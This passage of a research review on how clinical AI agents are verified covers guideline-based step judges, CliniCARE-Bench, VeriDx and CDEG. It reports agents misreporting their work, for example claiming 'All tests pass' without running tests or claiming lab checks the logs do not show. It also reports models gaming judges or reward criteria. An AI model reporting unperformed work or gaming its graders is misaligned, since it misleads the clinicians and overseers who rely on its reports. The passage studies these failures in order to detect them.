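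Steps that each follow a guideline can also cause harm in combination. Dumbreck, Flynn and colleagues (2015), in *Drug-disease and drug-drug interactions*, looked for interactions among the drugs that 12 NICE guidelines recommend. Drugs from the heart failure guideline were involved in 111 potentially serious interactions, and that guideline explicitly discussed none of them. "Potentially serious" refers to the severity of the harm, not its likelihood. *Adoption of Clinical Decision Support in Multimorbidity* cites a hypothetical 79-year-old woman with five chronic diseases who would need 12 drugs in 19 daily doses if her doctors followed every guideline. A verifier that checks each prescription only against the guideline that recommends it could accept all 12.

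Giving a model every guideline can make it perform worse. In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026), a system that planned cancer treatment agreed with the reference plan 15.7 percentage points less often when it received all nine guidelines instead of only the relevant one. That system wrote plans rather than judging them, but a judge could have similar trouble finding the relevant passage.

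### Old, weak and missing recommendations

Expert bodies take years to write a guideline and update it infrequently. Tseng and colleagues searched publications up to 2018, and the most current Canadian guidelines they found for asthma and rheumatoid arthritis dated from 2012. A verifier that uses an outdated guideline raises a false alarm when an agent follows newer evidence and misses the error when an agent follows advice that experts have since abandoned. *Position* (Kaul and Khurshid, 2026), a paper on why medical AI should learn from real treatment outcomes, describes a plan from OpenEvidence, an AI service for doctors, that relied on guidelines from 2018 and ignored both newer guidelines and precise laboratory measurements from the patient. A verifier using the 2018 guidelines would probably have accepted the plan.

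Recommendations also differ in how much evidence supports them. Some are based on large trials, and others only on the consensus of the experts who wrote them. Only half of the 18 Canadian guidelines met Tseng and colleagues' standard for high quality, and they graded evidence in different ways. None of the six faults in GLEAN's prompt depends on how strong a recommendation is. GLEAN's judge may therefore reject a departure from a weak recommendation as firmly as one from a strong recommendation, which would add false alarms.

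For some rare diseases, there may be no guideline. Kaul and Khurshid give an example of a check against a document that did not cover the patient. A 28-year-old woman with a rare metabolic disease had repeated attacks of pancreatitis. She also carried a variant of the gene involved in cystic fibrosis, and the cystic fibrosis drug ivacaftor ended the attacks. Kaul and Khurshid asked Google's Gemini to check possible answers about this treatment against the drug's official label. The label does not discuss such unapproved uses, and Gemini accepted "ineffective" as the correct answer.

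When they attached the published case report, Gemini chose the right answer, "effective, with low certainty". It still answered "ineffective" for an invented patient whose pancreatitis came from alcohol, so it was not just favouring the drug. Although a label is not a guideline, a verifier could easily make the same mistake with a guideline that doesn't mention the patient's disease, and raise a false alarm about the treatment that worked. In diagnosis, missed errors may be more dangerous than false alarms, because an agent that mistakes a rare disease for a common one also leads GLEAN to the wrong guideline.

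### Good reasons to depart from the text

Sometimes a guideline is current and covers the disease, but following it is still wrong for the patient. Kaul and Khurshid describe an 87-year-old woman with heart failure and swollen feet. She took diltiazem, a heart drug that can cause swelling, and furosemide, which removes fluid but also lowers potassium, so she also needed potassium tablets. Her physician recognised the chain of side effects, stopped the diltiazem and reduced the furosemide. OpenEvidence gave what it called a "guideline-directed" answer, which was to increase the furosemide and add two more drugs, although the woman already had trouble taking her medicines as prescribed.

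A verifier with a heart failure guideline would probably accept the higher dose and reject the lower one, so it would miss one error and raise one false alarm for the same patient. To avoid this, it would have to check why she was taking each drug, which a guideline for a single disease rarely explains. Kaul and Khurshid chose this case to support their argument, so it does not show how common such situations are.

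Large studies generally find that physicians follow guidelines only 55% to 60% of the time, according to Kaul and Khurshid. Many departures are probably mistakes due to outdated training or lack of knowledge, but the percentages do not show how many are justified. The same uncertainty affects comparisons between agents and physicians. In Bao and colleagues' study, a language model judged 88.2% of Decision2Care's drug decisions guideline-adherent, compared with 81.4% for the care that patients received on their first day. Some of that gap may reflect departures that physicians made for good reasons not visible to the judge.

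Sometimes an agent appears to depart from a guideline only because the checklist omits the guideline's exceptions. For one of their treatment measures, Bao and colleagues kept an older benchmark's rule that every patient with diverticulitis needs antibiotics. They note that the American guideline allows doctors to treat selected uncomplicated cases without antibiotics. An agent that used this exception would lose points even though it followed the guideline.

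### Why guidelines are still useful

The alternatives have problems too. *ClinicalBench* (2026) tested a program that checked answers about patients' records by looking for keywords from a reference answer. The program wrongly rejected 97 of 240 answers, and 63% of these rejections came from errors in the reference answers. Criteria written by physicians often come from guidelines anyway. Kaul and Khurshid examined a benchmark with criteria written by clinicians and found that about 86% of those on clinical facts or decisions came directly from a passage in a guideline or similar document. They prefer data on how patients fared after treatment. Such data could reveal errors in the guidelines, but a patient's recovery is weak evidence of whether a particular blood test was necessary.

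A guideline's main advantage is that anyone can look up the passage and see whether the verifier applied it correctly. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts reviewed 100 claims that an automated verifier had accepted as consistent with European heart guidelines, and found five errors. After correcting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong (95% interval 0.7% to 6.7%). None of the five errors was made up from nothing. One claim gave a heart rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170, and another turned a moderately strong recommendation into a strong one.

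A second judge also helped to locate the errors. It disputed 11 of the 100 accepted claims in the sample, and 3 of those were wrong, compared with 2 of the other 89. These numbers are small, and checking a claim against a text is easier than deciding whether the text suits a patient. Still, the results suggest that a hospital could send physicians the steps on which two judges disagree.

An explicit standard is useful even when the agent is right to depart from it, if the agent has to explain why. If an agent reduced the 87-year-old woman's furosemide, the verifier could quote the recommendation to increase it and ask for a reason. The agent might answer that the swelling began after she started diltiazem, which a physician could check in her medication history. To do this, the verifier would need to cite the relevant passage and have a separate verdict for departures with a stated reason,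 so that a physician can distinguish them from steps where the agent overlooked the guideline.

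## CliniCARE-Bench: many specific criteria in place of one verdict

GLEAN's judge gives its whole assessment of a step in a single token. Clinicians can instead write a list of narrow questions for the judge to answer one by one, such as whether the agent looked up every kidney value after a scan. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses such lists to test agents that investigate hospital records. The benchmark came out in August 2026 and is mainly the work of the company Scale AI.

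### What the agent investigates

The agents in CliniCARE-Bench review past care rather than diagnose a patient step by step. They answer a question about that care, such as whether doctors followed a sepsis protocol. This task is close to a step verifier's job, except that the agent has to find the evidence itself.

The benchmark has 25 such questions, called scenarios, each with 30 patients from MIMIC-IV, for 750 cases in total. The agent searches one patient's record with tools for laboratory values, notes, drugs and imaging. It can also run calculations and read a fixed collection of guidelines and other policies. It then writes a report that cites its evidence and gives one of four verdicts: yes, no, "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous".

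In one scenario, the agent must determine whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours after a CT scan. It compares the patient's creatinine with an earlier baseline.

| Verdict | Main condition |
|---|---|
| Yes | At least one value in the 48 hours is 0.3 mg/dL above the baseline or 1.5 times as high |
| No | There are at least two values, and none reaches either threshold |
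| Lack of data | There is no baseline, or there are too few values to rule out a peak |
| Medically ambiguous | The patient is on long-term dialysis, so creatinine no longer reflects the patient's own kidneys |

GLEAN's judge has no equivalent of the last two options. The 16 systems tested used them too rarely. When one of these two was the correct verdict, the systems answered yes or no in 21% to 55% of cases. They made the opposite error, declining to answer a question that the record settled, in only 7% to 17%.

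The reference verdicts came from three AI systems that knew the full rules and voted on each case. Clinicians reviewed a sample of 75 cases and agreed with the majority verdict in 64 of the 70 that had one (91%). They worked from the three systems' reports instead of searching the records, which may have raised the agreement.

### Required and forbidden actions

For each scenario, a board of clinicians wrote four to nine required actions and three to eight forbidden ones. The forbidden actions are mostly shortcuts, such as inferring a diagnosis from an administrative code alone. Each action carries one or two points. The judge, GPT-5.5, reads the agent's final report and a log of everything the agent looked up or calculated, then marks whether the agent took each action.

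The judge credits an agent's written account of its methods only if it matches the log. If the two differ, the judge grades what the agent actually did. The table applies this rule to the kidney scenario. The list and the run are invented, but they follow the scenario's published rules.

| Item | Points | Did the agent do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Required: establish the baseline creatinine | 2 | Yes |
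| Required: check every value in the 48 hours after the scan | 2 | No. The report claims it, but the log shows that the agent retrieved only the first value |
| Required: check for long-term dialysis | 2 | Yes |
| Required: confirm the time of the scan | 1 | Yes |
| Forbidden: treat the time of the order as the time of the scan | −2 | No |
| Forbidden: claim that the scan caused the injury | −1 | Yes |

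The process score is the number of points earned, minus the penalties, as a share of the points available for required actions:

process score = max(0, (points earned − penalties) / points available)

Here, the score is (5 − 1) / 7 ≈ 57%. The lower limit of zero matters because the penalties in one scenario add up to more than the points an agent can earn.

Defect-free accuracy is the share of runs in which the verdict is right and the agent does nothing forbidden. The run above gets no credit under this measure, even if its verdict is right, because the agent blamed the scan.

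### Right verdicts from forbidden shortcuts

The table shows the seven most accurate of the 16 systems. The gap is the difference between accuracy and defect-free accuracy, in percentage points.

| System | Accuracy | Defect-free accuracy | Gap | Process score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.1% | 71.3% | 4.8 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | 70.0% | 5.6 | 82.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.9% | 65.6% | 8.3 | 70.8% |
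| GLM-5.2 | 73.6% | 64.8% | 8.8 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.2% | 67.5% | 5.7 | 80.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 72.9% | 59.1% | 13.9 | 72.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 57.9% | 14.8 | 56.4% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are 3.4 points apart on accuracy, which checks only the verdict, but 13.4 points apart on defect-free accuracy. About one in five of Gemini's correct verdicts involved a forbidden action, compared with about one in sixteen for GPT-5.5.

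GPT-5.5 was one of the models tested, but it also served as the judge and cast one of the three votes on the reference verdicts. A panel of five judges gave similar overall process scores, so bias in its own favour probably does not explain the gaps. Its vote may still have raised its accuracy slightly in the 194 cases where the three voters disagreed.

In one case, a patient with cirrhosis came to hospital confused because the failing liver no longer cleared toxins from the blood. The agents had to determine whether the record established what had triggered the episode. Chatrath, Zhu and Xue (2026) explain in a shorter article on the benchmark that the agents found plausible triggers, such as the patient having stopped taking the medicine that removes the toxins. But the patient also had fluid in the abdomen that nobody had tested for infection, the most dangerous trigger, so the reference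 verdict was "lack of data".

Thirteen of the 16 systems answered yes or no anyway. Seven of them ruled out the infection without a fluid test, which the list forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did nothing forbidden and was the only system to get credit for raising the missing work-up, but it still answered no.

The three systems with the right verdict completed none of the five required actions, so their process score was zero. They still counted as successes in defect-free accuracy because they did nothing forbidden. Defect-free accuracy penalises shortcuts but not omissions, so it should always appear alongside the process score.

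Access to the guidelines made little difference. When Chatrath and colleagues removed the policy collection from five systems, accuracy changed by between −4.7 and +2.7 points, with no statistically significant changes. In GLEAN's tests, by contrast, the guideline text was the most useful component. The systems here are much larger than GLEAN's Qwen judges and may have learned the standards in training, and some of the questions include the rule to apply. With only 148 cases, the test could also have missed a modest effect.

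### What the log adds

Suppose a diagnosis agent writes that it checked a patient's kidney function before ordering a CT scan with contrast dye. A judge that reads only this account cannot tell whether the agent looked up the value. A log of the agent's tool calls shows whether it did, if the software running the tools writes the log and the agent cannot change it.

Agents sometimes report work they haven't done. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares software agents' reports with logs of their sessions. One agent wrote "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running any tests. A clinical agent could similarly report a normal troponin level that nobody had measured.

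A log also shows skipped steps that can't be detected from the final answer. *trajectory-judge* (2026), which covers customer-support agents, describes an agent that issues a refund without confirming the customer's eligibility. The reply to the customer can look perfect, so a judge that sees only the request and the reply has no evidence of the skipped check.

In CliniCARE-Bench, agents rarely invented records. For every system, at least 98.5% of the record numbers in its reports matched something it had retrieved. But 3% to 13% of the clinical claims lacked support in the evidence the agent cited for them. In most of these cases, the evidence was insufficient to confirm the claim but did not contradict it.

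A judge can do worse if the log includes the agent's description of its work. In *Don't Read the Log* (2026), three open models judged whether AI-generated video clips showed a requested event, such as a woman drinking from a mug. When they also received the agent's description, they accepted 78% to 90% of the clips in which the event was visibly missing. Leading closed models did not have this problem. The paper's remedy is to show the judge only the evidence that can establish each requirement. For a claim about kidney function, that would be the laboratory result, not the agent's summary of it.

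When a report and its log exceed about 500,000 characters, Chatrath and colleagues split them into parts and count an item as done if the judge finds it in any part. This works for required actions but can fail for forbidden ones. For example, if the forbidden action is ruling out an infection without a test result, the judge might see the conclusion in one part and the result only in another, and wrongly report a violation.

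Even a perfect log cannot reveal errors in the hospital record, and GLEAN's judge has the same limit. Clinicians can reduce the risk of relying on a wrong record by requiring a second source. One CliniCARE-Bench scenario is about whether a patient had a CT or MRI scan, and an order counts only if a radiology report confirms the scan. This rule would catch a cancelled scan, but not one that the radiologist misread. *HealthAgentBench* (2026) makes finding errors in the record a separate task, in which agents look for entries that researchers have deliberately corrupted.

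### Agreement with physicians on narrow questions

Chatrath and colleagues compared their five judges' process grades with one another, but not with physicians' grades. The judges agreed fairly well, with a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.65, and 16% of the criteria were contentious. The most contentious ones were often badly specified. One, for example, depended on a time limit for narrowing an antibiotic treatment but did not make that limit clear. Clinicians can therefore use disagreement between judges to find criteria to rewrite.

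Another benchmark does compare its judge with physicians. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten AI systems on 1,536 questions in Chinese. Physicians wrote 6,411 criteria for the answers and linked every criterion that makes a medical claim to a passage in a guideline, textbook or similar source. In the hardest group of questions, the model receives a real laboratory report and must recognise the clinical problem itself.

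Three senior physicians who had not helped write the criteria graded one model's answers to 159 of these questions, making 1,296 yes/no decisions each. The judge, the open model gpt-oss-120b, agreed with their majority on 94.5% of the decisions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86. Zhao and colleagues also compared each physician with a reference based on the other two, and the average kappa was 0.81.

| What the criterion covers | Judge's kappa | Physicians' average kappa |
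|---|---|---|
| Identifying the relevant findings | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Calculations | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Finding the evidence that applies | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Applying the evidence to the patient | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Recommending the next step | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Avoiding critical errors | 0.81 | 0.86 |

These values are far above the 0.21 that ClinTraj's judge reached on harm. Narrow criteria probably explain part of the difference, because there is little room for opinion about whether an answer contains a correct calculation. But grading a single written answer is also easier than judging decisions over a whole hospital stay, so the two results are not directly comparable.

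Agreement was lowest, for both the physicians and the judge, on applying evidence to the patient. This kind of criterion is also the closest to a step verifier's main task of deciding whether a guideline supports an action for a particular patient. Splitting a verdict into smaller questions makes it easier to see where people disagree, but some of those questions still require clinical judgment.

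The judge did worse than the average physician only on critical errors. This may be chance, because the answers contained few critical errors, but these are the errors a hospital would most want a verifier to catch.

The benchmark also shows that a criterion can measure something other than its name suggests. Models earned 16.5% of the points for finding the right evidence, but 36.6% for applying it. To get the points for finding evidence, an answer had to name a source, which the prompt did not ask for. A model could therefore choose the right guideline, apply it correctly and still lose those points.

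Longer answers also scored higher because they had more chances to meet a criterion. When Zhao and colleagues prompted two models for shorter or longer answers, scores rose by about 5.8 percentage points for every 1,000 characters added. Their main score limits this advantage somewhat by giving no points to any answer with a critical error.

### Criteria as a training reward

*FaithMed*, published in July 2026, uses 15 yes/no criteria to train a model that answers medical questions by searching for evidence. The judge applies different criteria to each step depending on what the model does in it.

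| Step | Example of a criterion |
|---|---|
| First step | The model states precisely what it needs to find out |
| Search | The query targets a specific gap in the model's knowledge |
| Any step after evidence arrives | The model's claims match the passages it cites |
| Final answer | The model admits uncertainty if the evidence is weak |

The model receives a reward for each step based on how well the step meets the criteria compared with similar steps in its other attempts. With these rewards, a small, 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered 61.2% of questions correctly, compared with 56.5% when only right answers earned a reward. When the researchers applied the same kind of feedback to whole trajectories instead of individual steps, accuracy was 56.8%. Feedback on each step seems to be worth the extra work, at least for small models.

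A model trained on a judge's verdicts may learn to score well with that judge instead of reasoning better. FaithMed did not test for this directly, and it acknowledges that models may learn to satisfy the criteria without eliminating unsupported claims. It compared the training judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash. Their average scores were almost identical (50% and 51%), and they agreed on 80% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.52. The high scores are therefore less likely to depend on one judge's quirks, but both judges come from Google and could share weaknesses. The better evidence is that the model also gave more correct answers, since the judge did not grade answer correctness.

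The criterion for avoiding premature closure seems particularly easy to game. It requires the model to name a tempting diagnosis, explain the evidence against it and switch to a better one. A model that considers the right diagnosis from the start can meet this criterion only by inventing a wrong first guess.

### What the lists cost

Writing good criteria takes a lot of expert time. Zhao and colleagues needed 14 clinicians from seven hospitals, and most of their criteria apply to only one question. Chatrath and colleagues used each list for all 30 patients in a scenario. *Health-SCORE* (2026) automatically selects suitable criteria for each prompt from a reusable set instead of having experts write new ones.

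Criteria also need updating when guidelines change. The links to source passages should help, because they show which criteria depend on a revised guideline. Zhao and colleagues have not yet tested this over successive versions.

Choosing which list to apply is also harder for diagnosis agents. In CliniCARE-Bench, the question is known in advance, so it is clear which list applies, but when a patient arrives in an emergency department, nobody knows the disease yet. Hospitals could instead write lists for common complaints. A list for chest pain might require an ECG and a troponin test, and forbid sending the patient home before the results are back. This would also avoid GLEAN's problem of choosing the guideline from a diagnosis that may be wrong.

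A list of criteria covers only what its writers foresaw. Suppose an agent correctly works out that a patient had kidney injury after a CT scan, but overlooks a dangerously high potassium level in the same blood test. If the list doesn't mention potassium, the agent can still get a perfect process score. A hospital could add an open question about any other serious problem, but the answers would probably be about as inconsistent as the harm ratings in ClinTraj.

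## VeriDx: checking for diagnoses and tests that are missing

A step verifier judges what an agent did, so it can easily overlook a test that the agent never ordered. The verifier in *VeriDx* (Cao and Chen, 2026) instead starts from each disease the agent is considering, checks what that disease would require, and edits the agent's plans before the next results arrive.

### Four sound steps and a missing test

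In this invented case, a 68-year-old woman with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways, comes to an emergency department short of breath. The cause is a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, but the agent's working diagnosis from the start is a COPD flare-up. GLEAN therefore retrieves a COPD guideline, which in this example does not mention clots.

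| Step | New information | Action | Why the judge accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known COPD, two days of worsening breathlessness, knee operation three weeks ago | Request a physical examination | The guideline begins with an examination |
| 2 | Wheezing, fast pulse, low oxygen | Order blood tests, an ECG and a chest X-ray | The guideline lists all three |
| 3 | No sign of infection or heart attack, clear X-ray | Measure the gases in the blood | The guideline recommends this when oxygen is low |
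| 4 | Low oxygen, normal carbon dioxide | Diagnose a COPD flare-up | The findings fit the guideline's description |

The steps never include the decisive test, a CT scan of the arteries in the lungs. If the judge scores the steps 0.80, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.90, GLEAN's discounted total is 4.02. With the same invented calibration values from the earlier example, GLEAN would assign 97% confidence to a wrong diagnosis.

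The prompt's rule against skipping required checks does not help here, because the COPD guideline does not require the scan. A judge with good medical knowledge might still object to step 4 because of the knee operation. GLEAN's differential checks could bring in a guideline on embolism, but they only adjust the scores of steps already taken, and they would not run at 97% confidence.

### Disease profiles and edits

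VeriDx covers only lung diseases. Cao and Chen used language models to turn 2,563 guidelines and reference documents into disease profiles, which physicians then reviewed. The entries below are invented.

| Part of the profile | Entry for a COPD flare-up |
|---|---|
| Core picture | Known COPD with worsening breathlessness, cough or sputum |
| Supporting findings | Wheezing, a recent cold |
| Findings against it | A new shadow on the chest X-ray |
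| Diseases easily mistaken for it | Pulmonary embolism, heart failure, pneumonia |
| Information to ask for | Recent surgery, swollen legs |
| Critical examinations | Chest X-ray, blood gases, and a CT scan if a clot is plausible |
| Conditions for closing the case | No dangerous alternative is still plausible |

The agent works through each case in three stages:

1. It reads the first description of the patient, then writes a differential diagnosis and a test plan. The verifier edits both, and the system releases only the results of tests on the plan.
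2. The agent updates its differential diagnosis and plans further tests. The verifier edits both again, and the system releases later evidence that is relevant to the current list and the tests ordered.
3. The agent gives its final diagnosis, its reasons and a treatment plan.

For each disease on the list, the verifier labels every requirement as satisfied, unresolved or violated. A test that nobody has done counts as unresolved, not as a negative result. The verifier may remove a disease only if there is explicit evidence against it. It may also add a disease that the agent overlooked or a test that a profile calls for, but it cannot rewrite the whole answer.

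VeriDx passes these changes to the agent as short hints in the next prompt. It presents added diseases as candidates already on the list, and added tests as ones whose results may follow. It presents removed diseases as excluded by strong counter-evidence and adds that each "should not be re-added".

The agent never considered embolism for the woman with COPD, but the COPD profile includes it, so the verifier could add it after the first stage and order the CT scan. VeriDx could still miss a disease that is neither on the agent's list nor in the profile of any disease on that list. If the agent names a disease that has no profile, VeriDx can generate one and presumably use it before a physician has reviewed it.

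### Separating the two kinds of edit

Cao and Chen tested VeriDx on 188 complex lung cases from real patients, with 1,455 medical images. The baseline was the same model without the verifier. They also tested two further conditions, one that kept only the verifier's edits to the diagnosis list and one that kept only its edits to the tests. A language-model judge compared the results with specialists' annotations. The table shows average scores for GPT-5.5, where 1 is the best possible.

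| What the judge scored | Baseline | Diagnosis edits only | Test edits only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial differential diagnosis | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Revision after new evidence | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Test plan | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Final diagnosis | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Reasons for the diagnosis | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Treatment plan | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.66 |

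Each kind of edit mainly improved the part of the work it changed. Together, they raised the final-diagnosis score by 0.11, compared with 0.04 and 0.03 separately. This makes sense because adding embolism to the list helps little if nobody orders the CT scan. Results were much the same for the other two models: the final-diagnosis score rose from 0.59 to 0.71 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.60 to 0.70 for Claude Opus 4.6.

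Without the profiles, GPT-5.5 scored only 0.36 for revision and 0.33 for the test plan, not far above the baseline. With profiles that specialists wrote by hand, it scored 0.71 and 0.66, only slightly higher than with the automatic ones.

With test edits only, the score for the initial differential diagnosis rose from 0.78 to 0.88. This is hard to explain, because Cao and Chen had restored the agent's original list, and editing the tests cannot improve a list the agent has already written. The same jump occurred with the other two models, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the verified runs differed from the baseline in some other way, part of the other gains may not come from the verifier's edits either.

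In another experiment, Cao and Chen replaced the agent's intermediate work with specialists' versions. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.36 with the specialists' first list and test plan, and to 0.88 when their second list and plan were added. The second list probably reveals much of the answer, so 0.88 is not a realistic target for a verifier. The accuracy measure is also puzzling, since the small and much older Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.56 without help, more than any of the newer models.

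### Evidence never gathered and evidence misread

The potential benefit of a verifier like VeriDx depends on how often agents fail because evidence is missing. In *CDEG*, Dai, Meng and colleagues (2026) studied this with an agent based on Gemini 3 Flash, which misdiagnosed 117 of 200 hospital patients from MIMIC data. GPT-5.5 then sorted the 117 failed trajectories by the evidence the agent had seen before its diagnosis.

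| Evidence before the diagnosis | Trajectories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete: the agent never gathered important evidence | 59 | 50% |
| Sufficient: the agent had the evidence but misread or overlooked it | 44 | 38% |
| Conflicting: the evidence supported competing diagnoses | 14 | 12% |

No physician checked this sorting. GPT-5.5 first listed the evidence without being given the diagnosis, but it had the correct diagnosis when it chose the category. Hindsight can make evidence look more conclusive than it was, so the true share of misread evidence may be lower than 38%. The large share of missing evidence fits the ClinTraj audit, where omissions were the most common failure.

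The type of verifier determines which of these failures it can catch.

| Check | Evidence never gathered | Evidence misread |
|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis only | Shows that the diagnosis is wrong, but not why | Shows that the diagnosis is wrong, but not why |
| Step verifier such as GLEAN | Only if the guideline for the agent's diagnosis requires the test | Yes, if the prompt contains both the finding and the agent's reading of it |
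| VeriDx | Yes, if a profile it consults calls for the test | Yes, if a profile lists the finding for or against a disease |

Even where a verifier can catch a failure in principle, it may not do so in practice, as the deleted prerequisites in MedPRMBench showed.

Dai and colleagues built CDEG to correct both kinds of failure. It learns from 573 other cases, which an agent worked through four times each. It compares right and wrong attempts at the same case to identify findings that could have changed the diagnosis. It keeps a finding only if GPT-5.5 switches diagnosis when the researchers add or highlight it. During a new case, CDEG prompts the agent either to gather a missing finding or to reconsider one it already has. The counts below are calculated from the published rates for the same 200 patients.

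| Prompts to the agent | Wrong diagnoses corrected (of 117) | Right diagnoses lost (of 83) | Right in total (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 83 |
| Gather evidence | 23 | 19 | 87 |
| Reconsider evidence | 35 | 23 | 95 |
| Both | 39 | 16 | 106 |

Missing evidence was the more common problem, yet prompts to gather it corrected fewer errors than prompts to reconsider. One reason may be that a new result helps only if the agent interprets it correctly. The prompt to reconsider also reveals more, because it names an alternative diagnosis, while the prompt to gather evidence names only a type of evidence and a way to obtain it.

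### When the verifier removes the right disease

The 16 to 23 correct diagnoses lost in the last table show why tests of a verifier that changes what an agent does should count the right answers that become wrong. Some of these diagnoses might have changed in a plain rerun, because the agent's replies vary. But VeriDx has a feature that could make such losses permanent.

Suppose the agent does include embolism in its list for the woman with COPD, but the verifier wrongly treats her clear chest X-ray as strong evidence against it. An embolism often leaves the X-ray normal. VeriDx would remove embolism and tell the agent not to add it again. If nobody has ordered the CT scan by then, the agent may never learn of the error, because at the last stage the system releases only evidence relevant to the current list and the tests ordered. It could withhold a later finding that points to embolism.

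The rule that missing results do not count as negative does not prevent this error, because the X-ray result is present and the verifier misinterprets it. Cao and Chen acknowledge that a language model's early misreadings can lead to further errors, but they do not report how many diseases the verifier removed, how many removals were wrong, or how many correct final diagnoses became incorrect. The higher average score for the final diagnosis suggests that the edits helped more than they harmed, but it could hide a number of bad edits. Corrections also introduced new unsafe problems in the ClinTraj audit, so this risk should be measured separately.

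A less risky hint would call the disease unlikely and name the finding that should make the agent reconsider it. The verifier could also leave the list alone and only point out gaps. Long, Bao and Wei (2026) tested such a verifier, REFINE, in *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough*. It names the missing evidence and sends the agent back to collect it. *MeDxAgent* (2026) also uses gaps in the evidence to choose the next questions, including ones that would distinguish between the leading diagnoses.

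On 200 rare-disease cases, GPT-5-mini was right 68.0% of the time when it received all the information at once, but only 15.5% when it had to gather the evidence itself. REFINE raised this to 32.0%. Most of the improvement did not require a verifier, since GPT-5-mini reached 30.5% just by collecting evidence first and then diagnosing from a summary.

### The price of extra tests

The knee operation was a good reason to look for a clot, but a profile that required the same tests in every COPD flare-up would be a mistake. Rowe, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The investigation and prevalence of pulmonary embolism among emergency department patients*, studied 12,164 patients with flare-ups in Edmonton, Canada. Doctors tested 2,072 of them for embolism and diagnosed it in 41 while they were in the emergency department, or about one in 50 of those tested. They found clots in 18 untested patients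 after admission, so selective testing missed some. Tested patients typically spent about two hours longer in the emergency department, but their cases may have been more complicated.

A randomised trial in 18 Spanish hospitals, *Effect of a Pulmonary Embolism Diagnostic Strategy on Clinical Outcomes* (2021), found no clear benefit from routinely looking for clots. Within 90 days, 29.7% of patients in the extra-testing group had a symptomatic clot, returned to hospital with COPD or died, compared with 29.2% of those in the usual-care group. According to *Adjusted D-dimer cutoff levels to rule out pulmonary embolism*, doctors did not initially suspect a clot in any of these patients. The trial therefore provides little evidence about someone with a recent operation.

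VeriDx can make this distinction in principle, because its requirements depend on the patient's findings, but it is unclear whether it does so in practice. Cao and Chen define one rate for excessive testing and another for missed dangerous diagnoses, but they report neither. Their judge's assessment of the test plan also covers excessive testing, so the score of 0.64 may include some penalty for it, but they do not give the weight. They also do not report what the added tests would cost, how long they would take or what harm they might do.

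*MedAction* (2026) shows that at least the cost is easy to estimate. It used US government fee schedules to price the tests that agents ordered in 100 difficult cases. Training raised one agent's accuracy from 46% to 70% and its average test cost from $841 to $1,011 per case, an increase of about $700 for each additional correct diagnosis. Cao and Chen could make a similar estimate for VeriDx, because it marks every test that the verifier adds.
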